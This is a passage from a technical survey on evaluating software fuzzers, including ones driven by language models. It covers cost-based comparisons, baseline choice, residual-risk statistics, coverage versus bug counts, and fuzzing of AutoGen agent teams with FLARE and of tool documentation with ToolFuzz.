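A budget in model calls, or in tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), reflects monetary cost more closely. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) compares its fuzzer with ChatAFL on this basis because ChatAFL doesn't store all its test cases. Such a budget works for comparing two fuzzers that rely on language models, but not for comparisons with AFL++, which makes no model calls and uses only processor time.

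For someone choosing a tool, money seems the fairest basis for comparison, if the total includes hardware and preparation. A test that costs twice as much is worth buying only if it is at least twice as likely to expose a bug. Test counts are still useful as a second figure, because readers can use them to work out how much cheaper or faster a model would have to become. For example, Llama 3.1 would have needed to work about 19 times faster to match Csmith in three hours.

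Researchers often leave preparation time out of fuzzer comparisons. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 papers on directed fuzzers, which try to reach one chosen place in a program, such as a recent change. Most directed fuzzers have to rebuild the program for each new target. Six of the 12 papers use an analysis that probably lengthens the build considerably, but only two of those six try to measure the effect. If the build takes two hours and an ordinary fuzzer would reach the target in one, the directed fuzzer is slower overall, however fast it runs after the build. The comparisons of ELFuzz also omit the time it spends evolving a generator.

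### Choosing the opponent

Xia and colleagues compared Fuzz4All on C with Csmith and GrayC. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kitten* that these were the wrong baselines. Csmith and GrayC generate only well-defined programs because they are meant to expose optimisations that produce wrong results, and this limits the variety of their output. Fuzz4All is meant to find crashes and can generate any code, so it should be expected to reach more of the compiler.

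Xie and colleagues propose Kitten, the classical fuzzer that FunFuzz's developers later used for comparison, as a fairer baseline. Kitten parses existing programs into trees using a published grammar of the language, then swaps parts between two trees or replaces, deletes and repeats parts within one. It can also insert or remove single words, which may break the grammar. They compared it with Fuzz4All and Grammarinator, another grammar-based fuzzer that doesn't use a language model, in three 24-hour runs on each compiler. The table gives the averages.

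| Compiler | Thousand lines covered: Kitten / Grammarinator / Fuzz4All | Bugs per run: Kitten / Grammarinator / Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | 256 / 232 / 173 | 19.3 / 11.0 / 5.7 |
| LLVM | 572 / 562 / 520 | 20.3 / 5.0 / 0.3 |
| rustc (Rust) | 268 / 238 / 200 | 15.7 / 3.7 / 0 |

Fuzz4All covered less code than Kitten even in GCC's front end, where its many invalid programs might have helped it. The comparison has its own bias, though, because Xie and colleagues built Kitten and also wrote the component that let Fuzz4All test Rust. Kitten and Grammarinator also started from the compilers' own test suites, which are unusually good seeds. Fuzz4All uses no seeds, so part of Kitten's lead may reflect the work of the people who wrote those suites. A tester who has such a suite can simply use it, but someone testing a new language's compiler may not have one.

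The same thing had happened to an earlier generation of tools. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Compiler Testing* (Tian et al., 2023) compared the first version of Kitten with program generators built on older neural networks. Kitten found 34 distinct crashes, while the neural generators found one.

By 2026 several teams had rerun Fuzz4All or ChatAFL. The FunFuzz and FeatureFuzz papers each reran Fuzz4All with a newer model, and both times a fuzzer that made no model calls while running covered more code. Wang, Xiang and colleagues reproduced little of ChatAFL's originally reported gain in code coverage, and ChatAFL did no better than AFLNet on most industrial protocols. All of these teams were promoting a rival fuzzer. No team without one appears to have rerun either tool, so the Csmith replication is still the closest thing to an independent check on a language-model fuzzer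 for compilers.

Directed fuzzing shows how badly an outdated baseline can mislead researchers. The first directed fuzzer, AFLGo, appeared in 2017 as an extension of AFL. Most of its successors build on AFLGo or AFL, and nearly all the papers compare against AFLGo, although neither program has had a significant update for years. A slow base fuzzer makes a technique's overhead look small. Suppose a technique adds a tenth of a millisecond to every run. A fuzzer that takes one millisecond per run loses about 9% of its speed, but a modern fuzzer that takes only a tenth of a millisecond loses half.

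Some newer directed fuzzers build on AFL++ but are still compared with AFLGo, so readers can't tell whether a gain comes from the new method or from the years of engineering in AFL++. Geretto and colleagues rebuilt three directed methods on LibAFL, a modern fuzzing library, so that only the method differed. AFLGo's original method beat the two later ones, but plain LibAFL, which doesn't steer toward a target, did better overall than all three.

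Fuzzers that use language models often also introduce new seeds, new harnesses and a new base fuzzer, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the model. The best check is to run the same fuzzer with the model switched off and everything else unchanged. ChatAFL's evaluation came close to this by adding the model's three functions to AFLNet one at a time.

### Luck and faulty instruments

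Fuzzing is random, so one run proves little. The directed-fuzzing papers repeated their experiments between once and 40 times. When a run reaches its time limit without finding the bug, some papers drop the bug from the analysis and others record the limit as the time taken to find it. If two runs find a bug after two hours and a third has found nothing after 24, recording 24 gives an average of 9.3 hours, although the third run might have needed 30 hours or 3,000. Geretto and colleagues recommend survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that can handle times known only to exceed some value.

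*The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) cites a survey in which almost a quarter of fuzzing papers lacked a comparison with a suitable competing fuzzer and few gave reliable measures of uncertainty. The paper itself examines the coverage figures that FuzzBench produces. To save time, FuzzBench's measuring code calculates some counts by subtraction. The number of times a condition was false is the number of times the program tested it minus the number of times it was true. In SQLite, several threads updated the counters at once and an increment was lost, so the subtraction gave minus one, which the tool recorded as about 18 quintillion executions.

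Another problem appeared in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. Its C++ code makes heavy use of templates, from which the compiler produces a separate version of the code for each type of data. FuzzBench merges these versions when it counts branches, and by that count LibAFL came first with 11,073 branches to AFL++'s 10,920. When Holl and colleagues counted each version separately, the two were effectively tied, with 21,044 branches for AFL++ and 21,042.5 for LibAFL. All four figures are medians over ten trials. A change of counting rule can therefore erase a 1.4% lead. Honggfuzz, one of the four fuzzers they tested, covered the fewest branches under both rules.

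These results are preliminary and cover three of FuzzBench's 23 programs, but they make small differences hard to interpret, including the gaps of less than one percentage point between Lu and colleagues' models and AFL++ on several programs. The 36-point gap on SQLite is far too large to come from such faults.

A replication can go wrong as well. NEUZZ is a fuzzer that uses a small neural network to decide which parts of an input to change. In 2023 Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller published MLFuzz, a re-evaluation which concluded that NEUZZ's advantage over AFL didn't hold. NEUZZ's developers replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) that the re-evaluation contained four errors:

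- NEUZZ ran in a slow mode that starts a new process for every input, while its rivals ran in a mode that can be 10 to 20 times faster.
- A wrong function name crashed the neural network part of the way through, and the MLFuzz team recorded the coverage up to that point as the 24-hour result.
- The network learned from inputs derived from several unrelated seeds, although NEUZZ needs inputs that differ only slightly from one another.
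- NEUZZ saves its results in two folders, and the team counted only one.

After correcting these errors, She and colleagues ran NEUZZ and AFL five times on four FuzzBench programs. NEUZZ covered 2% to 34% more code on all four, at about the same speed. The first two errors are the strongest part of the reply, because anyone can check them in the MLFuzz code. The new experiment is weaker because NEUZZ's own developers ran it, on only four programs. It also doesn't show that NEUZZ beats AFL++, because it compared NEUZZ with AFL.

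She and colleagues also complain that the MLFuzz team never wrote to ask them for help. Anyone repeating another team's experiment could avoid many such errors by asking that team. The dispute is also a reason to be cautious about Lu and colleagues' negative result, since a fault in the set-up would produce the same unchanging SQLite figure.

### Newer models and simpler tools

Better models create a further difficulty, because researchers often build elaborate systems to make up for what a model can't do, and the next model may not need them. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, tested this on unit tests, short pieces of code that call one part of a program and check the result.

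They took four tools whose developers had evaluated them on older models, mainly GPT-3.5, and ran them on GPT-4o-mini. HITS breaks a method into smaller pieces and prompts for tests of each. SymPrompt lists the paths through a method and prompts for a test of each. CoverUp gives the model the lines its tests missed, and TestSpark adds related code to the prompt. The plain alternative gives the model the code and prompts for tests that cover all of one method, then returns any error messages for up to five rounds of repair.

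On six complete Java projects with 3,657 methods in total, the plain approach covered 50% of the lines, compared with 42% for HITS, 41% for SymPrompt, 39% for CoverUp and 24% for TestSpark. The plain tests caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted in the code, against 28% for the best of the four tools. The plain approach also ranked first with two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Averaged over the three models, it made 11,815 requests, fewer than HITS (16,735) but more than SymPrompt (5,602).

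The lead is uneven across projects. HITS had the highest branch coverage on four of the six. The plain approach had the highest on only one, an Amazon library, where it covered 32% of branches and HITS covered 5%. All four older tools did badly on that library, so something about it may have broken them.

For fuzzers, the result suggests that a new tool should have to beat both a plain request to the same model and a strong classical fuzzer. Some of the fuzzing evidence supports this. A newer model raised FuzzAgent's coverage about as much as the tool's coverage analysis did, and Vikram's coding agent, given little more than the source code, mostly beat human-written generators.

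But unit-test generation has different goals from fuzzing. Before measuring coverage, Konstantinou and colleagues removed every generated test that failed, which is normal when the aim is a working test suite. A fuzzer is meant to produce failures, and this filter would have discarded any test that exposed a real bug along with the faulty ones. A unit-test tool also doesn't need the unusual combinations that crash compilers, or many thousands of tests a day.

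Simple feedback was useful even in their experiment. When they first asked for tests of whole classes, then only for tests of the methods whose branches had been missed, coverage rose from 50% to 52% and the number of requests fell by about 10%. On compilers, FunFuzz and FeatureFuzz both beat Fuzz4All when the tools shared a model, so the extra machinery still helped there. But Fuzz4All also has machinery of its own, and the models tested were small or medium-sized. A more decisive test would give a current large model a plain request for hard C programs and compare the results with those of FeatureFuzz and Kitten at equal cost.

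## What probability theory says about cost and about finding nothing

### When a slower generator pays

Suppose a test costs g to make and e to run, in seconds or in money, and exposes a failure with probability p. The average number of failures per unit of cost is then p/(g + e). A language model gives a better return than a random generator when

p_model / p_random > (g_model + e) / (g_random + e)

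The left side is how many times as often the model's tests expose a failure, and the right side is how many times as much each one costs in total. Running a test costs the same whichever program wrote it, so a high running cost brings the right side closer to 1.

In the three-hour replication by Ricardo and colleagues, Csmith produced a program every 5.2 seconds and Llama 3.1 produced one every 58 seconds. If running a test takes almost no time, the right side is 58/5.2, so Llama's tests must be about 11 times as likely to expose a failure to break even. They were about 0.6 times as likely. If each test took an hour to run, the right side would be 3,658/3,605, or about 1.015, and an advantage of 1.5% would be enough. The table gives the break-even points in between.

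| Failures per test, model relative to random generator | Running time per test above which the model wins |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | about 9 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 100 seconds |
| 2 times | 48 seconds |
| 5 times | 8 seconds |
| 10 times | under 1 second |

If each run took an hour, a tester would also discard programs that don't compile before running them. Llama 3.1 made a compiling program about every 105 seconds, which raises the right side to 1.03. Its compiling programs showed a regression 1.04 times as often as Csmith's. Csmith found 19 times as many regressions in three hours, but the same data would put Llama 3.1 very slightly ahead with hour-long runs, though not by a reliable margin.

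The inequality treats p as fixed and counts every failure, including repeats of the same bug. In a real campaign, the chance of exposing a new bug falls as the easy ones turn up, and it may fall at a different rate for each generator.

### Thoroughness against speed

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) account for repeated tests. They divide all possible inputs into groups, so that either every input in a group exposes the same error or none exposes any. A random tester draws inputs uniformly and will often hit a group it has already tested. An ideal systematic tester tries each group exactly once, but each of its tests takes c times as long, where c includes the time to run the test and so matches the right side of the inequality above. Neither tester knows which groups expose errors.

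The systematic tester progresses at a steady rate, while the random tester starts fast and slows down. With 100 groups of equal size and c = 2, the systematic tester has covered 40% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the random tester has covered 55%. After 160 units, both have covered 80%.

Böhme and Paul prove an upper limit on c that applies to any program. If the goal is to test groups that together hold a share x of all inputs, the random tester should reach that goal first once c exceeds 1/(2.718 × x × (1 − x)). For x = 90% the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. In practice it has to be faster still, because the break-even value is only about 2.6 when the groups are equal in size, and in their simulations c had to be well below the limit for the systematic tester to win.

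At Llama 3.1's elevenfold cost, even a perfectly thorough tester would do worse than random testing for a target of 95%, because the highest cost ratio at which it could compete is 7.7. If the cost ratio were 1.015 and the groups were equal, the thorough tester would be ahead once the two had covered about 3% of the inputs.

A language model is worse than the ideal tester in that it repeats itself, but it may have some idea of where the errors are, from the source code or old bug reports. The proof assumes that no tester has such knowledge, so the theorem limits the benefit of thoroughness but not of a good guess. Covering a large share of inputs is also a poor goal for a security tester, because a bug that needs exactly 65,536 slices in a video frame occupies a tiny part of the input space.

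Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when that should find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, the hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. ChatAFL follows a similar rule by calling its language model only after coverage has stalled.

### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows with computing power. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time may require doubling the number of machines again.

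Common bugs turn up first, so the remaining bugs are rarer and take more inputs to find. A bug that one input in a thousand triggers takes about a thousand inputs to find, and bugs that are ten and a hundred times rarer take about ten thousand and a hundred thousand. The expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all the bugs, where p is the probability that a single input triggers a given bug. When these probabilities are spread over many orders of magnitude, multiplying n by a fixed factor adds roughly the same number of bugs each time.

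Böhme and Falk recorded long campaigns and rescaled the clock instead of running thousands of machines, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. The result about finding known bugs faster follows directly from that method, but the result about new bugs is an empirical observation about long campaigns. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained at least 97% of the variation. The rule isn't exact for coverage. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more than eight, while coverage of libxml2 unexpectedly sped up partway through.

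Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports an experiment with extra processors. The team, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on 22 Java projects containing 54 vulnerabilities. One configuration used 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target, and the other used 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times the processor time. The larger run reached 29 of the dangerous calls where the vulnerabilities are located, compared with 26 for the smaller one, but it couldn't exploit any of the three extra ones. Both runs exploited eight vulnerabilities. Half of the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

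Team Atlanta then added agents that read the code, write inputs to reach a dangerous call and try to turn them into working exploits. With the open model GLM-5, this system exploited 35 vulnerabilities for $392, while the large fuzzing run cost $3,264. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the small fuzzing run found as much as the large one. If cost is proportional to processor time, the small run cost about $98, or $12 for each of its eight vulnerabilities, which is close to GLM-5's $11. Fuzzing was reasonable value for those eight and very poor value after that, as the hybrid rule would predict. The team built both the system and the benchmark, and planted 15 of the 54 vulnerabilities.

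### What a quiet campaign proves

A fuzzing campaign eventually stops finding failures. If every run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

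Ten thousand runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. Slow tests, where a clever generator helps most, are hard to run that many times. If each run takes an hour and they are done one at a time, only 24 fit in a day, and 24 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12%.

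The 3/n bound uses only the fact that no run failed. A tester who also records what each run did can learn more. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for species. Each behaviour of the program, such as a branch it takes, is a species, and each input is a sample that shows one or more of them. Testers can therefore use the statistics that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen.

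The most useful of these tools is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour. It equals the share of inputs so far whose behaviour occurred exactly once. If a tester runs 10,000 inputs, each with one behaviour, and 12 of those behaviours occur only once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

Exactly 12 of the 10,000 inputs produced a behaviour that none of the other 9,999 produced. Each of those behaviours would have been new to someone who had seen all the other inputs, so about 0.12% of inputs produce new behaviour at this stage of the campaign.

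A first failure would itself be something new, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, provided the campaign has found none. In the example, this limit is 0.12%, looser than the 0.03% from the 3/n rule, but the estimate also shows whether the campaign is still discovering things. The estimate depends on what the tester records, and a record of covered lines could look complete while a bug like the one in GCC's vectoriser remained.

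The simple formula goes wrong when one run shows many behaviours at once, as nearly every real run does. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely used part that contains very long paths. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is about 0.04. The hundredth run enters the rare part and executes about a thousand new pieces, which raises the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. This happens because the formula counts every new piece of code, rather than counting the runs that reach new code.

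Lee and Böhme count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. The example has three such runs, which gives 3%. They tested this correction on eight programs by fuzzing without coverage feedback, then running the same number of additional inputs and counting how many reached new code. After 24 hours on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had run only once, but they came from just 59 runs. In the follow-up, 58 runs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the correction's median error was a fifth of the simple formula's. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below a chosen level would waste about a seventh as much time with the correction as with the simple formula.

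### When earlier results choose the next input

These calculations assume that every input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Purely random fuzzing meets this assumption, but coverage-guided fuzzing doesn't, because each input that reaches new code joins the pool and changes what the fuzzer tries next. Fuzz4All also violates it, because its prompts contain earlier programs.

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting error, called adaptive bias, as the difference between how many new behaviours the next input adds with coverage feedback and how many it adds without. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided campaigns. Underestimating the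 risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a tester may stop too early.

This happens because the fuzzer saves any input that reaches a new branch and makes many variations of it, most of which take the same branch. The branch soon no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimated chance of a discovery falls. Meanwhile, the saved input has brought the fuzzer closer to code it could not reach before, so the true chance may have risen.

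Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. The reset estimator uses only inputs generated since the last seed, or the last few seeds, joined the pool. The pool doesn't change between additions, so during that time the fuzzer behaves like a random one. The mean local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates the chance that a mutation of that seed will reveal something new, and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

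The reset estimator is still sometimes too low. The mean local estimator did best in the 2021 experiments, but it treats a seed that the fuzzer has never used as certain to produce something new, so many unused seeds push the estimate up. It also has the same difficulty with runs that show many behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme's correction reduced its error by up to a factor of ten.

Both methods estimate only the next input's chance of finding something new, given the current pool. Deciding whether to continue for another day requires forecasting how the pool will develop. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues work on that forecast in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, so that a tester can, for example, stop a fuzzer that will soon find fewer than ten new branches every 15 minutes.

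A simpler proposal is to wait until as many behaviours have occurred once as have occurred twice. Some researchers argue that by then feedback no longer biases the ordinary estimators, which are reliable from that point on. The proof behind this rule covers only the case where all behaviours are equally likely, which is not true of any real program. In February 2026, Attanayake and colleagues registered a plan to test the rule by running the same fuzzer with feedback turned off and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known exactly. They note that the bias could also level off or grow again later in a campaign.

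### The generator and the world

The mismatch between the generator's inputs and users' inputs is a larger problem than adaptive bias. Even a perfect estimate gives only the chance that the generator's next input will fail. Csmith, for example, went six months without finding a bug in GCC or Clang. At about five seconds per program, a single machine would have tried some three million programs in that time, enough to put the failure rate on Csmith's programs below one in a million. That bound doesn't apply to programs Csmith can't generate.

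The same applies to language models. A tester can make independent draws by giving a model the same prompt every time, and the 3/n bound holds for whatever the model tends to write in response to that prompt. If the model never uses a particular feature, no number of runs will reveal a bug in that feature.

Suppose no input is more than w times as common in use as in the generator's output. The failure rate in use is then at most w times the generator's failure rate, so n runs without a failure bound it at 3w/n. With w = 20 and 10,000 such runs, the bound is 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the generator's own failure rate. If the generator can't produce an input that occurs in use, w is infinite and the runs give no bound.

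Testers rarely know w. They might estimate it for a web server from its logs, but they could hardly do so for a new compiler feature or for an attacker, who deliberately looks for rare inputs. Without w, a high failure count also doesn't show that failures are common in use, as with the FeatureFuzz crashes on invalid programs.

### How well coverage predicts bugs

When a campaign finds no bugs, testers usually compare fuzzers by coverage. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) checked whether this is justified by running ten classical fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs, partly by hand. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the programs, although the researchers had picked versions from projects with a record of many bugs.

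Coverage and the number of bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the measurements were taken throughout each campaign and both quantities can only rise over time. They would correlate to some extent even if they had little to do with each other.

To choose a fuzzer, we need to know whether the one with more coverage also finds more bugs. The ten fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. For pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the share of programs on which the one with more coverage found fewer bugs was usually 10% to 20%. Rankings after one hour also agreed only moderately with rankings after 23 hours, which is another reason not to rely on the one-hour results from Lu and colleagues' experiment with models and AFL++.

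Part of the disagreement comes from the bug counts themselves. For *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this thousands of times on FuzzBench data and on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs. For the last row of the table, they ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other.

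| How the fuzzers were ranked on the two halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by coverage was a better way to predict which would find the most bugs on new programs than ranking them by bugs found. On Magma, the two rankings did about equally well. Bugs are so rare that a fuzzer's total depends heavily on which programs the tester chose, and a bug ranking from a single program was almost useless for predicting the results on another. Several of the bug totals for language-model fuzzers come from one or two compilers, so they are weak evidence about which fuzzer would do best on other programs.

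Neither study included a fuzzer that uses a language model, and most of the tools were close relatives of AFL that change inputs in similar ways. Coverage may be a worse guide when the tools differ more. For example, between GrayC and AFL++ on GCC, the fuzzer with more coverage found far fewer crashes.

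## Experiments that fuzz small systems of language-model agents

Code coverage is a rough guide to how thoroughly a campaign has tested a compiler, but a much poorer one for a team of agents, whose behaviour depends mostly on prompts and model output. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough, so developers rely on their own judgement, for example by collecting unusual cases or setting a tolerable failure rate. Their tests also miss much of the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the branches in that code whose outcome depends on model output. Developers' tests covered tool-call handling better than any other component, but tried every outcome for only 63 of its 165 such branches.

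### How FLARE tests a team

*FLARE*, from April 2026, presents a fuzzer of the same name for teams of agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework. Its running example is ShortsMaker, a team of four agents that makes short videos. A script writer writes the text, a voice actor and a graphic designer turn it into sound and pictures, and a director combines these into a video and ends the work.

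Before the campaign, one model reads the source code and writes a specification of how the agents depend on one another, how the work should end, what each agent has to do and how it should use its tools. The model's prompt also contains AutoGen's rules, so that it can work out what a setting means. In the specification, the director has to produce the video once the sound and pictures are ready, and end the work once the video exists.

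A second model lists what the fuzzer should try to cover. For each agent, it lists the expected behaviours and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns in a row, carrying on after the work should have ended, and drifting outside the assigned role. It then lists the orders in which the agents are allowed to speak. ShortsMaker has only one order if the developer fixes it, but two if the agents can choose, because the voice actor and the designer both need the script but don't need each other's work.

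Each test consists of a user request, a model configuration and a starting order of agents. FLARE then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a test from the pool at random, favouring tests that have raised coverage before.
2. It picks one agent and changes the temperature of its model (a setting that controls how random the output is), switches it to a different family of model, does both, or changes nothing.
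3. If the agents choose who speaks next, it also picks a new starting order at random.
4. It runs the team and records a log.
5. A language model matches the log to the listed behaviours and speaking orders.
6. If coverage has risen, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that test and that kind of change again. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.

When the time runs out, two models judge the logs. One looks for violations of the specification and the other checks its findings, and they continue until they agree or reach a round limit. They read shortened logs containing the order of speakers, the tool calls, a flag for runs that timed out or looped, and sentences from the beginning, middle and end of each message. Both models may therefore miss a mistake elsewhere in a long message.

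FLARE found that the director agent in ShortsMaker never ended the work. The director needed another turn to finish after producing the video, but the team's settings didn't allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the team went into a loop. Each agent's instructions made sense on their own, and no agent crashed, so an oracle that looks only for crashes would have missed the problem.

### Results on 16 applications

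FLARE's developers tested it on 16 open-source AutoGen applications of 80 to 550 lines, including a grant writer, a chess simulation and several report generators. Nine of the 16 come from two GitHub repositories, one of them titled "AI Agentic Design Patterns with AutoGen". For comparison, they adapted three existing fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer uses a language model to vary the user's request, while PythonFuzz and Frelatage are classical fuzzers for Python programs.

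| | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal speaking orders covered | 96.9% | 84.4% | 87.4% | 71.9% |
| Listed behaviours of single agents covered | 91.4% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Behavioural failures found | 56 | no oracle | no oracle | no oracle |

FLARE covered every legal speaking order in 15 of the 16 applications and half of them in the remaining one. Its whole lead over LLM-Fuzzer came from the chess simulation and an application that explains images, where LLM-Fuzzer covered no legal speaking orders.

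FLARE had no real advantage over LLM-Fuzzer within single agents. Both covered all of the expected behaviours in every application and differed only in their coverage of the three kinds of misbehaviour. The score counts these failures too, so a team of agents that works perfectly can't reach 100%. The FLARE paper attributes the small difference to the simplicity of the applications, in which many agents have a single task that an ordinary run exercises.

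The 56 behavioural failures include 25 in which an agent did its task wrongly, 16 that involved tools, 11 in which the work ended too early or not at all, and 4 in which agents spoke in the wrong order. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed listings in Milan. In another, an agent wrote a script that needed a software package that doesn't exist, and the team had no way to recover when the script failed.

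The comparison of 56 failures with none tests the oracle more than the search. The three rivals could detect only crashes, and on crashes FLARE did no better than LLM-Fuzzer. Running FLARE's judges on the rivals' logs would have shown how many behavioural failures those fuzzers also triggered, but the developers don't report doing this.

### How far to trust the 56 failures

The developers checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of the 64 parts correct. They don't report a similar check of the failures, so FLARE has no published false-positive rate. Even with a correct specification, the judges could misread a log or treat a harmless departure from it as a failure.

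Switching the model behind FLARE from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Pro raised the number of behavioural failures from 56 to 67, while the number of crashes stayed at 5. The developers attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, but the extra 11 could also be false alarms. The switch changed the specification and the coverage measurements as well as the judging, and it required new runs, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the judging alone. A more informative test would give both models the same logs and have people check the cases on which they disagree.

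*FLARE* also has small inconsistencies in its counts. Its introduction gives 61 behavioural failures plus 5 crashes, while its results give 56 plus 5, or 61 in all. One table lists 11 failures to end the work properly, but the accompanying text accounts for only 10.

FLARE doesn't report a control showing how many of the failures would appear if someone reran the application unchanged. The director's problem in ShortsMaker comes from a fixed setting, so it would probably appear in any run that got as far as a finished video. Six of the other failures came from a limit on the number of rounds that was too low for the task. Those are real defects, but a developer might have found them by running the application once and reading the log. The confusion of Rome with Milan could be a chance error or an effect of the changed temperature or model.

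FLARE's records may already contain part of the answer. One of its options in step 2 is to change nothing, and when the speaking order is fixed, such a test is an undisturbed run. A proper control would need repeated runs, because a single rerun will miss a failure that happens 20% of the time in four cases out of five. By the 3/n rule, about 15 clean reruns are needed to show that the rate is below 20%. Doing this for all 56 failures would take 840 runs, which seems feasible for applications this small.

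Repeated runs matter because agents respond differently to the same disturbance. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fed false information to agents in simulated shops and airlines, across 1,191 runs. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it hadn't. The agent could discover this by looking up the booking again, but the result of the same fault varied from run to run. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. The agent ignored the evidence in the first group but hadn't yet seen it in the second, so a single run can give a misleading picture of what is wrong with the agent.

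In the same experiment, automated analysis could detect that an agent had relied on the false information, but it couldn't reliably find the step where the agent first did so. FLARE's model judges must both report a failure and identify the part of the log that caused it, and they are probably less reliable at the second task.

### Why FLARE doesn't change the request

FLARE never changes the user's request during the search. Its developers reason that a different request would change what counts as a correct result, so the specification would no longer apply. A model invents some situations at the outset, when it writes the starting requests from the application's documentation. After that, FLARE varies only which agents do the work, the temperature and the starting order, choosing these variations at random with weights.

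In Fuzz4All and ChatAFL, the model mainly helped by writing inputs that random changes would almost never produce. FLARE uses models to read the code, measure coverage and judge the results, but its search doesn't use them to invent harder situations. Its results are therefore evidence that models can help define and recognise failures in agent teams, but they provide little evidence about whether models can find the circumstances that cause those failures.

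Changing the model is still a sensible test for a developer who means to support several models. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines model coverage as the share of an agent's intended models used in testing. But a failure that appears only with a model the developer never meant to use isn't a defect in the application as people run it.

### Oracles with measured false alarms

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests the documentation that tells an agent what each of its tools does and how to call it. Even a competent agent may call a tool wrongly if the documentation leaves something out. In one example, an agent had a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology, the agent put "2020" among the search words, and the tool returned a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a special format for dates, which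 the tool's documentation didn't mention. After the researchers added the date format to the documentation, the agent found a paper from 2020.

ToolFuzz looks for inputs that crash a tool and for wrong answers. It finds the crashes with ordinary fuzzing, then uses a model to turn each bad input into a request that a user might plausibly make. To find wrong answers, it has a model write a request in several equivalent ways, for example by replacing "San Francisco" with "SF". The first check looks for differences across these versions in how the agent called the tool, and the second looks for differences in its answers. For the third, a model answers the request several times without the tool, and a judge compares the most common answer with the agent's. ToolFuzz reports a wrong answer only if all three checks fail.

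On 32 publicly available tools, ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 requests as producing wrong answers. The researchers checked them all by hand and found 622 real errors and 534 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 46%. Two simpler methods, in which one model wrote the requests and another judged the answers, had false-alarm rates of 91% and 92% and found 11 and 15 real errors. The 622 errors are counted by request, so many could share a cause. ToolFuzz flags a request only when all three checks fail, so it misses an agent that gives the same wrong answer however the user phrases the request.

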